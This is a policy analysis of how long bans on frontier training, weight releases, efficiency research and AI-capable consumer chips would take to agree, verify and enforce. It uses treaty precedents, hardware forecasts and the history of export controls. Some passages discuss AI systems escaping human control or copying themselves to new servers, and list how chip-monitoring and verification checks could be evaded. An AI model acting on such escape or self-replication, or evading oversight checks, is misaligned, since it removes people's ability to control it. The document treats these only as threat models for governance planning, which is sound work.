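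A ban on releasing weights would have to come within about four to eight months of a dangerous capability appearing in frontier models, because large open-weight models trail the frontier by about that long. Once the weights are out, the ban has failed, even if no home computer can run the models yet. There should be more time to ban training dangerous models at home, since the central guess is that this will become possible in the early to middle 2030s.

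Sometimes there is no warning. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. One RTX 5090 could do that much computation in about two weeks, so people could train a dangerous specialised model at home with that much compute as soon as someone worked out how to build it. Developers can also miss a dangerous ability in testing and release the model's weights. Toner adds that a new technique could suddenly make existing public models much better at hacking.

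Toner doesn't apply the buffer to AI systems that escape human control. The first such system would already be the disaster, so to prevent it a government would have to act on the forecast alone, before a large company's model showed the ability to escape.

### Recognising the danger and agreeing what to do

In the biology example, about ten months passed between the developer's warning and AISI's results. Six months to a year seems a reasonable allowance for recognizing the danger, though legislators might take longer to convince than testers.

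Governments can act quickly when they already have the powers. Astral Codex Ten gives two American examples from 2026. In January the administration made chipmakers check who their customers were, and hardly anyone noticed. Later it banned Anthropic's Claude Fable because of its hacking ability, until the company promised more safeguards.

New legislation takes longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later. In the United States, a law against superintelligence is still at an early stage. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Senator Sanders, who announced a bill in September 2026, as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Even the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario assumes that its proposals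 stay politically impossible until 2028 or 2029.

Measures that a president can introduce alone are also easy to remove. President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report very large training runs, in October 2023, and the next administration revoked it 15 months later, in January 2025. Any American ban that needs more than four years to take full effect has to survive at least one presidential election.

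A ban on large training runs would need a treaty, because a ban in one country does little if another country keeps training. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presents a draft treaty and cites several older ones as precedents. The table shows how long some of those, and a few others, took to come into force after the first formal talks or draft.

| Treaty | Talks or draft | In force | Years |
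|---|---|---|---|
| New START (US and Russian nuclear weapons) | April 2009 | February 2011 | 1.8 |
| Montreal Protocol (chemicals that destroy ozone) | December 1986 | January 1989 | 2.1 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | March 1970 | 4.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | March 1975 | 5.7 |
| INF Treaty (US and Soviet medium-range missiles) | November 1981 | June 1988 | 6.5 |
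| START I (US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons) | June 1982 | December 1994 | 12.4 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | April 1997 | 17 |

The median is 5.7 years, which understates how long treaties take because the table includes only those that succeeded. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force.

The two fastest treaties built on earlier agreements. New START reused much of what the United States and Russia had learned from START I, and the Montreal Protocol followed a 1985 framework convention. Countries could likewise agree on a framework for AI before they agree on limits. The Montreal Protocol also affected a smaller market than an AI treaty would. Scher puts the market for the banned chemicals at around $10 billion and guesses that the AI industry is roughly 30 times as large.

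The work continues after a ban enters into force. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear non-proliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even then, it was enforceable mainly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI chips are a similar bottleneck for now, but gaming cards are already in people's homes.

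A shock can make countries agree much faster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the attacks of September 11th and the Cuban Missile Crisis as threats that produced quick cooperation, even between rivals. The UN Security Council passed binding rules on terrorist financing 17 days after the attacks, and a partial ban on nuclear tests came into force within a year of the missile crisis. Talks on that test ban had started in 1958, though, so the crisis brought existing negotiations to a conclusion. Relying on a shock also means acting only after it happens, and if it involves dangerous model weights, the damage may be permanent.

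Long negotiations also give people time to prepare to get around a ban. Scher worries that a government expecting inspectors in a year would use that time to set up a secret data centre. Similarly, gamers and small companies could buy unrestricted cards before the new rules began.

### Building the checks

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) has the most detailed list of estimates for how long each check would take to design and put into use. These are some of them.

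| Check | Time |
|---|---|
| Register of AI chips and their locations | under 1 year |
| Satellite searches for data centres | under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves data centres | under 2 years |
| Secure processor and tamper-proof case added to existing AI chips | 1–3 years |
| AI chips that prove their location by how fast they answer signals | 2–4 years |
| New AI chips with stronger security built in | 2–5 years |

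These times are closer to minimums than forecasts, because Scher and Thiergart assume political will on the scale of America's response to September 11th and treat the work of thousands of people as easy to organise once the technology exists. They call these "very optimistic assumptions" and say they have low confidence in most of the numbers.

One other estimate is shorter and another is longer. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the plan, gives one to two years to develop the verification technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that circuits that count an AI chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be in enough chips, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

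Ansari's figures come from a January 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, Forecasting AI Futures calls a report from the same think tank and month the best expert forecast it could find. Progress since then might shorten Ansari's times, but how much is unclear, partly because the report gives no costs. Scher and Thiergart also cite the report's authors for several of their mechanisms, so the agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

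Market growth provides a rough check on the four years for new chips to spread. If the world's AI chip capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, chips made in the next two years would provide 91% of all capacity by the end of that period, even if every old chip stayed in use. Reaching 98.5%, the share of chips that Plan A aims to track, would take three and a half years. A treaty that slowed AI chip production would lengthen the wait, because old chips would remain a large part of the total for longer.

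Some checks are nearly ready. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation. They think the hardware checks need much more research, and that until then states could get around them. H100s already have counters that record their operations, but Ansari notes that engineers designed these to find faults and that they can be tampered with, so they would suit a country checking cooperative companies better than two rivals checking each other.

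Almost none of this helps with home computers. Baker and colleagues deal with projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. A whistleblower programme depends on a project having enough staff that one of them might object, so it wouldn't help with someone training a model alone at home. Scher's draft treaty doesn't cover gaming cards and starts at the equivalent of eight H100s, which cost $200,000 to $300,000 when he presented it. Scher and Thiergart say that if small models became dangerous, governments might have to monitor machines as ordinary as laptops, but they don't estimate how long building a monitoring system would take.

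It is more practical to check consumer chips at the factory than in people's homes. Scher guesses that about three factories make the main component of practically all AI chips. Ordinary laptop and phone chips come from more factories, but there are still far fewer factories than owners.

### Waiting for old machines to wear out

Suppose a government requires all new consumer chips to be unable to train AI, and manufacturers manage to design such chips. The machines already in people's homes would still work, and how long they remain in use depends heavily on how people replace them.

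If devices retire at random, with a mean life of five years, the share of the old stock left after t years is

share left = e^(−t/5)

This falls to 5% when t = 5 × ln 20, or about 15 years. If every device instead lasts exactly six years, the last old one stops working six years after the final sale. The table assumes that the old devices are evenly spread in age when the new rule begins.

| Years after the last old chip is sold | Random retirement, mean of five years | Fixed life of six years |
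|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 50% |
| 6 | 30% | none |
| 10 | 14% | none |
| 15 | 5% | none |

The two models hardly differ for the first three years. Almost all the difference is in the last third of the machines, which are the ones that matter if somebody wants to get around the law.

Real devices fall between the two. People tend to replace phones after three or four years and computers after five or six, but they often sell or keep the old ones, so the devices remain available after their first owners stop using them. Nvidia's GTX 1060, a gaming graphics card released in July 2016, was still the most common card among users of the games shop Steam in autumn 2022. A ban would probably slow replacement further, because old cards that can train AI would become more valuable once shops stopped selling new ones.

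Five percent of the 7 billion phones and computers in use is 350 million, the low end of the AI Futures Project's estimate of how many could together train a frontier model with the methods of mid-2026. By mid-2035, at a catch-up rate of 3, training the same model would take at most 36,000 devices. If old devices were retired at random, it would take about 61 years for 7 billion of them to fall to that number.

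A government could buy old machines back instead of waiting. That would be hopeless for 7 billion devices, but it might work for top gaming cards. A million RTX 5090s would cost about $7 billion at today's prices, which a large country could afford. But owners who wanted to train something dangerous would be the least likely to sell.

### Allowing for a wrong forecast

Forecasts of AI progress can change by more than the lead time a ban needs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes a large survey of experts in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. A survey one year earlier had put it at 2060. How researchers frame the question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

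Those surveys cover AI in general. Forecasts for home computers vary less, but only because they take the target as given. One card could train a 5×10²⁶ FLOP system from autumn 2032 at a catch-up rate of 6, or from autumn 2029 at a rate of 60. A planner who expects the slower rate but wants to be safe against the faster one needs a margin of three years. For running a model on a gaming card, the forecasts range from one to two and a half years, so the planner needs a margin of about one year.

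Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several possible futures and to choose observable triggers for reconsidering their plans. Their examples include AI completing multi-week software projects without help and AI taking over more than half of AI research. Triggers are a good way to avoid arguing about dates, but they help only if they occur at least one lead time before the danger. Longer lead times make such early triggers harder to find.

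### Three earlier limits on ordinary hardware

Governments and companies have tried to restrict ordinary computers before, and the results are not encouraging for a limit that has to last 6 to 15 years.

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of powerful computers, using limits set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), but ordinary computers kept exceeding those limits.

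| When | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195, the official definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones in about 50 countries, including China and Russia |
| January 2000 | 6,500 before exporters to those countries had to notify the government |
| January 2001 (announced) | 85,000 |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 |

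In August 1999, Apple announced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Exporters still had to notify the government before sending computers above that speed to about 50 countries. Apple used this in an advertisement that showed the computer surrounded by tanks. President Clinton had announced higher limits that July, but a 1997 law gave Congress 180 days to review a change in the notification level, so the old level stayed in force until January 2000. Congress later cut the review period to 60 days.

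Within three years and seven months, the limit of 2,000 had gone from covering only machines of military interest to covering desktops. Raising it made sense for a government that wanted to control only the best computers of the day, but would not for one worried about a particular ability, because a computer that can do something dangerous doesn't become safe when everybody has one. Toner makes this distinction between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets, and it also applies to training thresholds.

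The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose a systemic risk. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise this threshold to 10²⁶ as frontier models grow. But to keep covering models of the same ability, the threshold would have to fall, because training them takes less compute each year. A system that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train when the act came into force in August 2024 would take about 8×10²³ by December 2026 at a catch-up rate of 3 per year, or 1.5×10²³ at a rate of 6.

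The American chip rules of October 2023 covered a gaming card, the RTX 4090, which had been on sale for a year. The rules require a licence to export a chip to China if it scores 4,800 or more. The score is the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles, and the RTX 4090 scored about 5,300. IAPS explains that high-end gaming cards qualify for an exception, at the discretion of the agency in charge, because their makers don't design or market them for data centres. Ten weeks after the rules came out, Nvidia nevertheless launched a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which scored about 4,700.

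A threshold like this can work quickly on new sales, but chipmakers can design products that fall just below it. IAPS knew of no technical definition that chipmakers couldn't get around, and advised keeping the distinction between consumer and data-centre chips for the time being. Ordinary gaming cards are also approaching the threshold. Nvidia's second-best, the RTX 5080, scores about 3,600. If gaming cards improved by a factor of 1.4 a year, its equivalent would pass the 4,800 threshold in about ten months. The memory shortage has probably made this limit last longer than the people who set it could have expected.

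Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent for a redesigned consumer chip. Miners were buying gaming cards faster than Nvidia could make them, so in February 2021 it launched the RTX 3060 with a limit that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum. In March Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. In May it put a stronger limit on more cards. By August miners had restored those cards to about 70% of their full mining speed, and in May 2022, almost exactly a year after the stronger limit was introduced, a mining company announced software that restored full speed.

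Miners had a direct financial reason to break the limit, and Nvidia was protecting the supply of cards for gamers, which justifies much less security than a dangerous technology would. Better locks are possible. Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, resisted software pirates for about a decade. But a console is easier to lock than a graphics card, because it has to run only software that Microsoft approves, while a graphics card has to run whatever its owner writes. The arithmetic in AI training also looks much like the arithmetic in other programs. Scher and Thiergart mention that somebody has already used Amazon's Inferentia, a chip built for running models, to train one.

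If a lock fails after one year and the cards last six years, most of the cards sold under the new rule become old hardware too, and the wait starts again.

### Lead times for the four kinds of ban

The table combines the parts, in years, for the four things a ban could cover, assuming each step starts when the previous one ends.

| Ban on | Recognise | Agree | Build | Old hardware | Margin | Law passes before danger | Work starts before danger |
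|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 0.5–1 | 2–6.5 | 1–5 | 0 | 3 | 4–8 | 6.5–15.5 |
| Releasing weights | 0.5–1 | 0.5–3.5 | 0–1 | 0 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–6.5 |
| Efficiency research | 0.5–1 | 2–6.5 | 1–3 | 0 | 3 | 4–6 | 6.5–13.5 |
| Consumer chips that can train AI | 0.5–1 | 2–6.5 | 2–4 | 6–15 | 3 | 11–22 | 13.5–29.5 |

The assumptions behind it are:

- Three of the bans need a treaty, which takes between two years, like the Montreal Protocol, and six and a half, like the INF Treaty.
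- A ban on releasing weights needs only national rules, but in both the United States and China, since most leading open-weight models are Chinese. Existing powers might be enough within six months, while a law like the EU's AI Act takes about three and a half years.
- The checks on large training runs range from a register of AI chips to new secure ones. Consumer chips take two to four years to redesign, in line with Scher and Thiergart's estimates for chips that can run models but not train them.
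- One to three years for checking a research ban is a guess. Scher proposes interviews and auditors inside companies, but isn't sure that they would work.
- Inspectors can count existing AI chips where they stand, so a training ban doesn't have to wait for old hardware. Nothing recalls weights or methods that are already public.

Building the checks during the negotiations would shorten the lead time by one to five years for large training runs and by two to four years for consumer chips. This is probably the easiest way to shorten it, because it commits nobody to a ban.

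"Danger" means something different in each row. A ban on large training runs has to be working before a data centre could train the dangerous system, which could be many years before a home computer could. A release ban has to be working before anyone publishes the weights. Recognising the danger and agreeing the rules take at least a year, even with no safety margin, but open-weight models catch up in four to eight months. Waiting for the dangerous ability to appear before imposing a release ban is therefore too late, unless the rules already exist and need only a decision to apply them.

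A research ban has two deadlines. *Why a research ban?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the ban has to come before powerful AI can be trained on consumer hardware, because any controls after that would be much harsher and would fail sooner. Scher's deadline, which may come first, is the point when AI does most of the research. Inspectors can plausibly keep track of the 1,000 or 2,000 technical staff at the top companies, or even 100,000 people in the wider field, but after that point they would have to find out what every capable model is working on.

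Consumer chips have the longest lead time by far. Suppose a law passed today, the redesign took two years, every old machine wore out after six more and nobody broke the new locks. The last unrestricted machines would be gone at the end of 2034. At a catch-up rate of 3, that is before one card could train a 5×10²⁶ FLOP system, in mid-2035, but at a rate of 6 it is two years too late. If the process started in 2029, when Plan A expects such measures to become politically possible, the last unrestricted machines would be gone in 2037, or in about 2043 if it started at Plan A's production trigger in the mid-2030s.

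## Whether bans would slow the approach

At a catch-up rate of 6, a law against unrestricted consumer chips would take full effect two years too late even if it passed today. That result assumes AI research continues at its present speed. A ban on large training runs or new data centres might slow that research, which would delay when home training becomes possible and give the slower bans more time to take effect.

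### Why better methods need more chips

Researchers can rarely work out on paper whether a new training method will help. They train a small model with it, compare that model with one trained the old way, and test the promising methods again on larger models. All of these tests use chips, and the larger ones are hard to skip because some methods that help large models a lot do little for small ones, or even harm them.

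A freeze on computing would also stop the progress that comes from using existing designs in bigger training runs, which needs no new ideas. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with the size of the run, so methods appear to improve as companies scale up the same design. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it can account for up to 2023 (on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer and a better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more text, both of which help more in larger runs.

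The same research gives some idea of how much small machines gain from better training methods. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, which an RTX 5090 finishes in about two minutes, a decade of better methods may have cut the compute needed by only 20-fold, a smaller gain than better chips brought. For runs of 1.3×10²² FLOP, the cut was about 3,360-fold. A gaming card can do 2.5×10²¹ FLOP in a year, which is much closer to the larger run, so people training at home probably get most of the savings found up to 2023. They would get less from newer methods that help only the very largest runs.

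Some research would run out if bans stopped chips and models from changing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a constant stream of work that tunes methods to a particular chip or model size. The gains from each round of tuning are limited, and the work continues only because chips and models keep changing.

Developers can improve training data with few chips by hiring experts to write examples. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data might explain most of what people call algorithmic progress. If so, a freeze would slow progress less than the transformer results imply.

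### A freeze in 2027 and a freeze in 2029

In 2026 Senator Sanders announced plans for a moratorium on new data centres, and readers of a post by Adam Scholl argued about how long it would delay advances in AI. One guessed that about half of algorithmic progress depends on growing computing power, and that without this growth AI would advance at a quarter of its present speed. A member of the AI Futures Project checked the guess with the group's forecasting model, introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

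The main milestone is an *automated coder*. The AI Futures Project defines this milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

| When computing stops growing | Automated coder | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years |
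| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

The developer also explained the 2027 result with a simpler calculation:

1. Computing for experiments grows about threefold a year and the workforce about twofold. By 2030 the group expects these rates to slow to about 2 and 1.5.
2. Interviews and surveys suggest that ten times as much computing for experiments multiplies research effort by 2.5. A hundred times as many workers multiplies it by perhaps 3.
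3. Growth in computing therefore raises research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.55 a year, and growth in the workforce by 1.1 to 1.2. Computing accounts for about 70% of the combined growth.
4. Without it, research effort grows at 30% of its former rate. Nothing changes on the first day, because researchers still have all their existing chips, but they fall further behind each year. Over the first 12 years, methods improve at about half their normal speed on average.
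5. The companies also stop getting bigger training runs, which roughly halves progress again.

The result is about a quarter of normal speed, the same as the reader's guess.

A freeze starting in 2029 would produce about eight years less delay than one starting in 2027. The freeze stops companies from adding chips but lets them keep the ones they have, and two more years of growth would give them four to nine times as much computing power. By 2029 they would also be only 1.2 years from an automated coder at normal speed, which is too little time for the gradual slowdown in research to have much effect.

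The date of the freeze matters even more if AI is closer than the calculation assumes. The calculation used the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, whose median date for an automated coder has since moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. With the new date, a freeze at the start of 2027 would come about 18 months before the milestone. That is much more like the 2029 row of the table, so the freeze would probably cause a delay of a few years at most.

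The weakest input is the factor of 2.5, which is based on what researchers say they would do with more chips. Others in the discussion expected a freeze to cause less delay. One thought that ending all chip production worldwide would make the wait only 1.3 to 3 times as long.

### What a freeze would mean for a home computer

This model forecasts what the leading companies will build, so its results apply only indirectly to home computers, and they apply differently to running an AI model than to training one.

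If a freeze delayed a new dangerous ability by nine years at the leading companies, it would delay running that ability at home by about as much, because people can't download a model before someone trains it. But a freeze would do little about abilities that models already have. Developers could keep fitting those abilities into smaller models, and owners could get more out of the models they had downloaded. For example, a model that solves half the problems it tries will solve about three quarters if it gets two independent attempts at each and the owner has a reliable way to check them. Early evidence also suggests that giving AI agents written instructions for a particular kind of job raises their success rates by about 16 percentage points.

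Bans would delay training at home by less. Home trainers don't rely on growing data centres, so a ban would delay them only by slowing the improvement in methods. Halving the speed of that improvement would reduce the catch-up rate to its square root, from 3 to 1.7 or from 6 to 2.4. If gaming cards keep improving 1.4-fold a year, the date when one card could train a 5×10²⁶ FLOP system in a year would move from mid-2035 to autumn 2040 at the lower rate, and from autumn 2032 to autumn 2036 at the higher.

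A four-year delay would be enough for the consumer-chip law to work in time. Under the optimistic assumptions, in which the last unrestricted machines are gone by the end of 2034, the law would be nearly two years early instead of two years late. At a catch-up rate of 60, the freeze would hardly help, because one card would be able to do the training in under three years, before research had slowed much.

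### A hundred years or fifteen

Participants also argued about Scholl's claim that superintelligence could in principle be trained on a laptop. One replied that it would be more than 100 years before governments had to choose between total surveillance and letting anyone build it. Another thought it more likely that in 10 to 15 years, something better than today's best models could be trained on a cluster 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as a laptop, which would barely count as a data centre.

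The two participants' forecasts assumed different policies. The longer estimate assumes that governments will act when they see the danger coming, halting improvements in chips and algorithms and requiring expensive AI chips to run only approved software, while the shorter one assumes that nobody will act. When the second participant laid out the calculation, the first agreed that 10 to 15 more years of algorithmic progress at current speeds would be enough, but saw no reason to let it continue that long.

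The estimate of 10 to 15 years is longer than published catch-up rates imply. A thousand laptops do about 3.3×10²² FLOP a year, so a 5×10²⁶ FLOP run needs 15,000 times their yearly output. If the catch-up rate is 3-fold a year and chips improve 1.4-fold a year, that gap closes in under seven years. For it to take 10 to 15 years, the catch-up rate would have to be 1.4- to 1.9-fold a year.

Keeping a 5×10²⁶ FLOP run out of reach of a single laptop for 100 years would require progress to stop almost completely. Chips and methods together could improve by no more than 18% a year. If methods stopped improving but laptops continued to get 1.4 times faster every year, a single laptop would be capable of the run after 49 years.

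A critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its Plan A scenario doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold. The critic imagined an agency of 200 people trying to decide whether a foreign company's paper on making chatbots smoother had also made them smarter. Several other companies would have copied the method by the time the agency reached a view. The critic thought physical things such as chips and factories seemed much easier to control.

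The next table gives the date when one gaming card could start a year-long run equivalent to 5×10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. The calculation assumes that a freeze on computing halves the speed at which methods improve, and that limits on research halve it again.

| Policy | Catch-up rate of 3 today | Catch-up rate of 6 today |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | mid-2035 | autumn 2032 |
| Computing freeze | autumn 2040 | autumn 2036 |
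| Computing freeze, and gaming cards stop improving | early 2049 | mid-2040 |
| Computing freeze and research limits | late 2046 | mid-2042 |
| Computing freeze and research limits, and gaming cards stop improving | 2071 | 2054 |

Even the strictest combination falls well short of a century, though it would give governments decades to replace old machines. The two halvings may also overlap, because a regulator might block experiments that a chip shortage would have prevented anyway.

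A staff member at Lightcone, an organisation that helped produce Plan A, thinks heavy limits on computing would gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even with no attempt to stop algorithmic research. They give no calculation for this estimate. It is longer than the nine years in the 2027 calculation, but "heavy" could mean removing existing chips as well as adding no more. It would be hard to delay home training by 15 years with a computing freeze alone unless the freeze also covered the chips in gaming cards.

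One proposal would slow the approach by destroying the factories and machines that make advanced chips. In reply, one of Plan A's authors imagined a secret project that kept 100,000 AI chips and still made methods 10 to 100 times more efficient between 2030 and 2040, which is a catch-up rate of 1.3 to 1.6 times a year. If those methods leaked and gaming cards had stopped improving, one card would need 27 to 53 years to close the gap, and few gaming cards might still work by then.

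### Would scarcity make researchers more inventive?

A chip shortage might push researchers to look for more efficient methods, because they would be less able to test ideas by brute force. The usual example is V3, which DeepSeek trained cheaply despite its limited access to the best chips. The savings came from compressing the model's working memory, using only part of the model for each token, and doing some of the arithmetic at lower precision.

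DeepSeek shows that a company short of chips can keep making progress, but it is weaker evidence that the shortage speeds progress up. DeepSeek's methods work best in very large training runs, and it could learn from companies that had more chips. Those companies stayed ahead of it, as one would expect if computing power helps research. Josephson concludes that limits on hardware slow progress but don't stop it, because improvements that work at any scale continue.

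People discussing Sanders' plan argued that researchers now choose whatever teaches them the most per month, even if it wastes chips. With fewer chips they would waste less, so a freeze would slow their research, but proportionally less than it cut their computing.

Governments should worry about this more for home machines than for the leading companies. People training AI at home benefit only from gains in efficiency, and a shortage would shift more of the remaining research towards efficiency. If total research fell by half but the share devoted to efficiency doubled, the freeze would not delay home training at all. I doubt the shift would be that large, because companies already have strong financial reasons to make training cheaper. But the dates in the table don't account for any shift, so they are probably somewhat too late.

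### Research that needs few experiments

Some researchers hope or fear that theoretical work could produce a new kind of AI with far less computing. A freeze would barely affect that work. Practical research doesn't always need a big cluster either. A critic of Josephson's conclusions pointed out that the transformer and two other important advances first appeared in experiments of about 10¹⁹ FLOP. An RTX 5090 could run one of those experiments in a day and a half.

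But researchers who find a method may not recognise its value. A researcher with one card might test a hundred changes that each seem slightly useful, and have no way to tell which would matter in a large run. Good predictions from small tests would partly solve this. The critic still expected losing chips to have a large effect, and estimated that the same researchers with a fifth of the computing would progress about half as fast.

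Nuclear research offers a partial precedent for controlling theoretical research. Since the 1970s, scientists have studied how to enrich uranium with lasers, which might one day be cheaper and harder to detect than present methods. According to one participant, governments step in when somebody tries to build an enrichment system but leave the basic laser research alone. The participant had read a 1980s book with a chapter on the technique that didn't mention it might help spread weapons. No very cheap method has appeared, but the controls are only a small part of the reason. Similar controls on AI might stop companies from using a discovery without stopping anyone from making it.

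### AI systems that do the research

Limits on human researchers would matter less if AI could replace them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed each experiment, a fixed coding agent ran it, and the model interpreted the results. They compared the models with the best attempt at each problem from a group of 24 human experts. A model that reaches the same score with half the computing counts as twice as efficient.

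A freeze would stop computing from growing threefold a year, and each doubling of efficiency would make up for about seven and a half months of that lost growth. The best models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months from 2023 until December 2025. Since then it has doubled about every three months, a 16-fold gain a year. Even the slow end of the uncertainty range, a doubling every five months, is a 5.3-fold gain a year. If this continued during a freeze, better choice of experiments would more than make up for the missing chips. But a freeze would probably slow the trend, because the models that choose experiments well come from the same growth in computing.

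*TasteVal* gave the models a problem to work on, so it did not test whether they could pick problems worth solving. Other parts of research also still seem hard for AI. In a July 2026 trial, AI agents managed the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of a research project. A second model, running in different software, failed in the same ways.

AI is quickly getting better at getting more out of a limited supply of chips, but on this evidence it can't yet replace human researchers. Newer models have come out since July, so the trial is worth repeating with them before anyone relies on the result.

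If AI does learn to do all of the research, how far could it get with a fixed supply of chips? Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) borrows a formula that economists use for labour and machinery:

pace of progress = (½ × computing^ρ + ½ × research labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Today's values are all set to 1. ρ describes how easily labour can replace computing. If ρ is below zero, progress has a top speed however many AI researchers there are. That top speed is about 6 times today's if ρ is −0.4, an estimate for American manufacturing, and 32 times if ρ is −0.2.

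Forethought expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, partly because better methods let each experiment use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. It also notes that the biggest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Companies can therefore run fewer experiments near that size than they could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. Josephson replies that the leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many of the effects that matter at scale.

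Forethought puts the chance of a *software intelligence explosion* at 10 to 40%. In such an explosion, better software would have the same effect within a year as 100,000 times more training computing, with no new hardware. The gap between one gaming card and a 5×10²⁶ FLOP run is 200,000-fold, and the explosion would cut it to twofold if the savings also worked on small runs. The AI Futures Model is less extreme, with extra coding labour multiplying research effort by at most 15, but a 15-fold increase would still far outweigh a freeze that only halves the speed of research.

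Automated researchers need chips to run on as well as for experiments. The critic of Josephson's conclusions therefore estimated that losing four fifths of the computing would slow fully automated research about 3.5-fold, compared with twofold for human researchers. As AI took over research, limits on chips would therefore become more effective and limits on people less effective. Someone using AI to do research at home would make very slow progress. One RTX 5090 could run about 250 experiments of 10¹⁹ FLOP in a year if it did nothing else, while a data centre with 100,000 H100s could do the same computing in about a minute.

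## The case for banning early, and the case against

An early ban buys more time than a late one, but people start paying for it before anyone knows how dangerous AI on home computers will be. The argument for banning early has five steps:

1. If methods and chips keep improving, people will eventually run, and later train, catastrophically dangerous AI on consumer hardware.
2. Governments could then stop them only by monitoring or locking machines that billions of people own, and might fail anyway.
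3. Nobody can take back a published method or a released set of weights.
4. No reliable signal will tell governments that the point is near.
5. Bans therefore have to take effect while training still needs data centres.

The third step is hard to dispute. Critics attack all the others.

### What governments could lose for good

Barnett makes the case most fully, and grades 15 ways of losing control over AI by how hard each would be to reverse.

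| Reversing it would be | What happens |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving. A new kind of AI needs far less computing, or models become dangerous just by running for longer. Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, releases one, or releases AI that can keep itself running without people. |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing AI chips or of new production. Distributed training gets good enough to avoid monitored data centres. Limits on research fail. Society comes to depend on AI. Geopolitical changes make a deal led by the United States and China harder. |
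| Possible | Developers find ways round chip monitoring. AI companies gain political influence. States refuse inspections or fail to punish violations. |

Training a dangerous model is in the top row even if its developer never releases it, because copies may remain even if the developer promises to delete it. AI that copies itself to new servers could be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, and warns that even those measures might fail.

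These grades are judgements, and the one for algorithms needs a qualification. Nobody can unpublish a method, but using one requires a suitable chip, and chips wear out. A government that had let the methods spread could still restrict new consumer chips and wait 6 to 15 years for the old ones to leave use, though an early ban is meant to make that unnecessary.

Barnett recommends much milder measures than a ban. Governments would track AI chips, keep chip factories in a few countries, and pay for research on monitoring. They would also require AI companies to report what their systems can do, and would start sharing information with rivals. They would encourage small buyers to rent computing over the internet instead of owning chips, so that the chips stay in a few large buildings. These measures would cost fairly little and make a later halt easier.

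But none of the five recommendations slows the improvement of algorithms, which Barnett counts among the losses that are almost impossible to reverse. A government could follow all five, and home training could still become possible on the same date. Barnett says that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research, so these measures are only a first step.

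### A treaty that bans research and a plan that publishes it

Barnett also co-wrote a much stricter proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt.

| What the treaty covers | Rule |
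|---|---|
| New training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| New training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it first, and it can use only methods on an approved list |
| New training below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty | No more than 10²³ FLOP |
| Chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s | Owners must move them into monitored facilities within 120 days |

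The treaty's upper limit on training compute is deliberately low. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would have prohibited it. Existing models would stay in use, including open-weight ones, which nobody could withdraw anyway.

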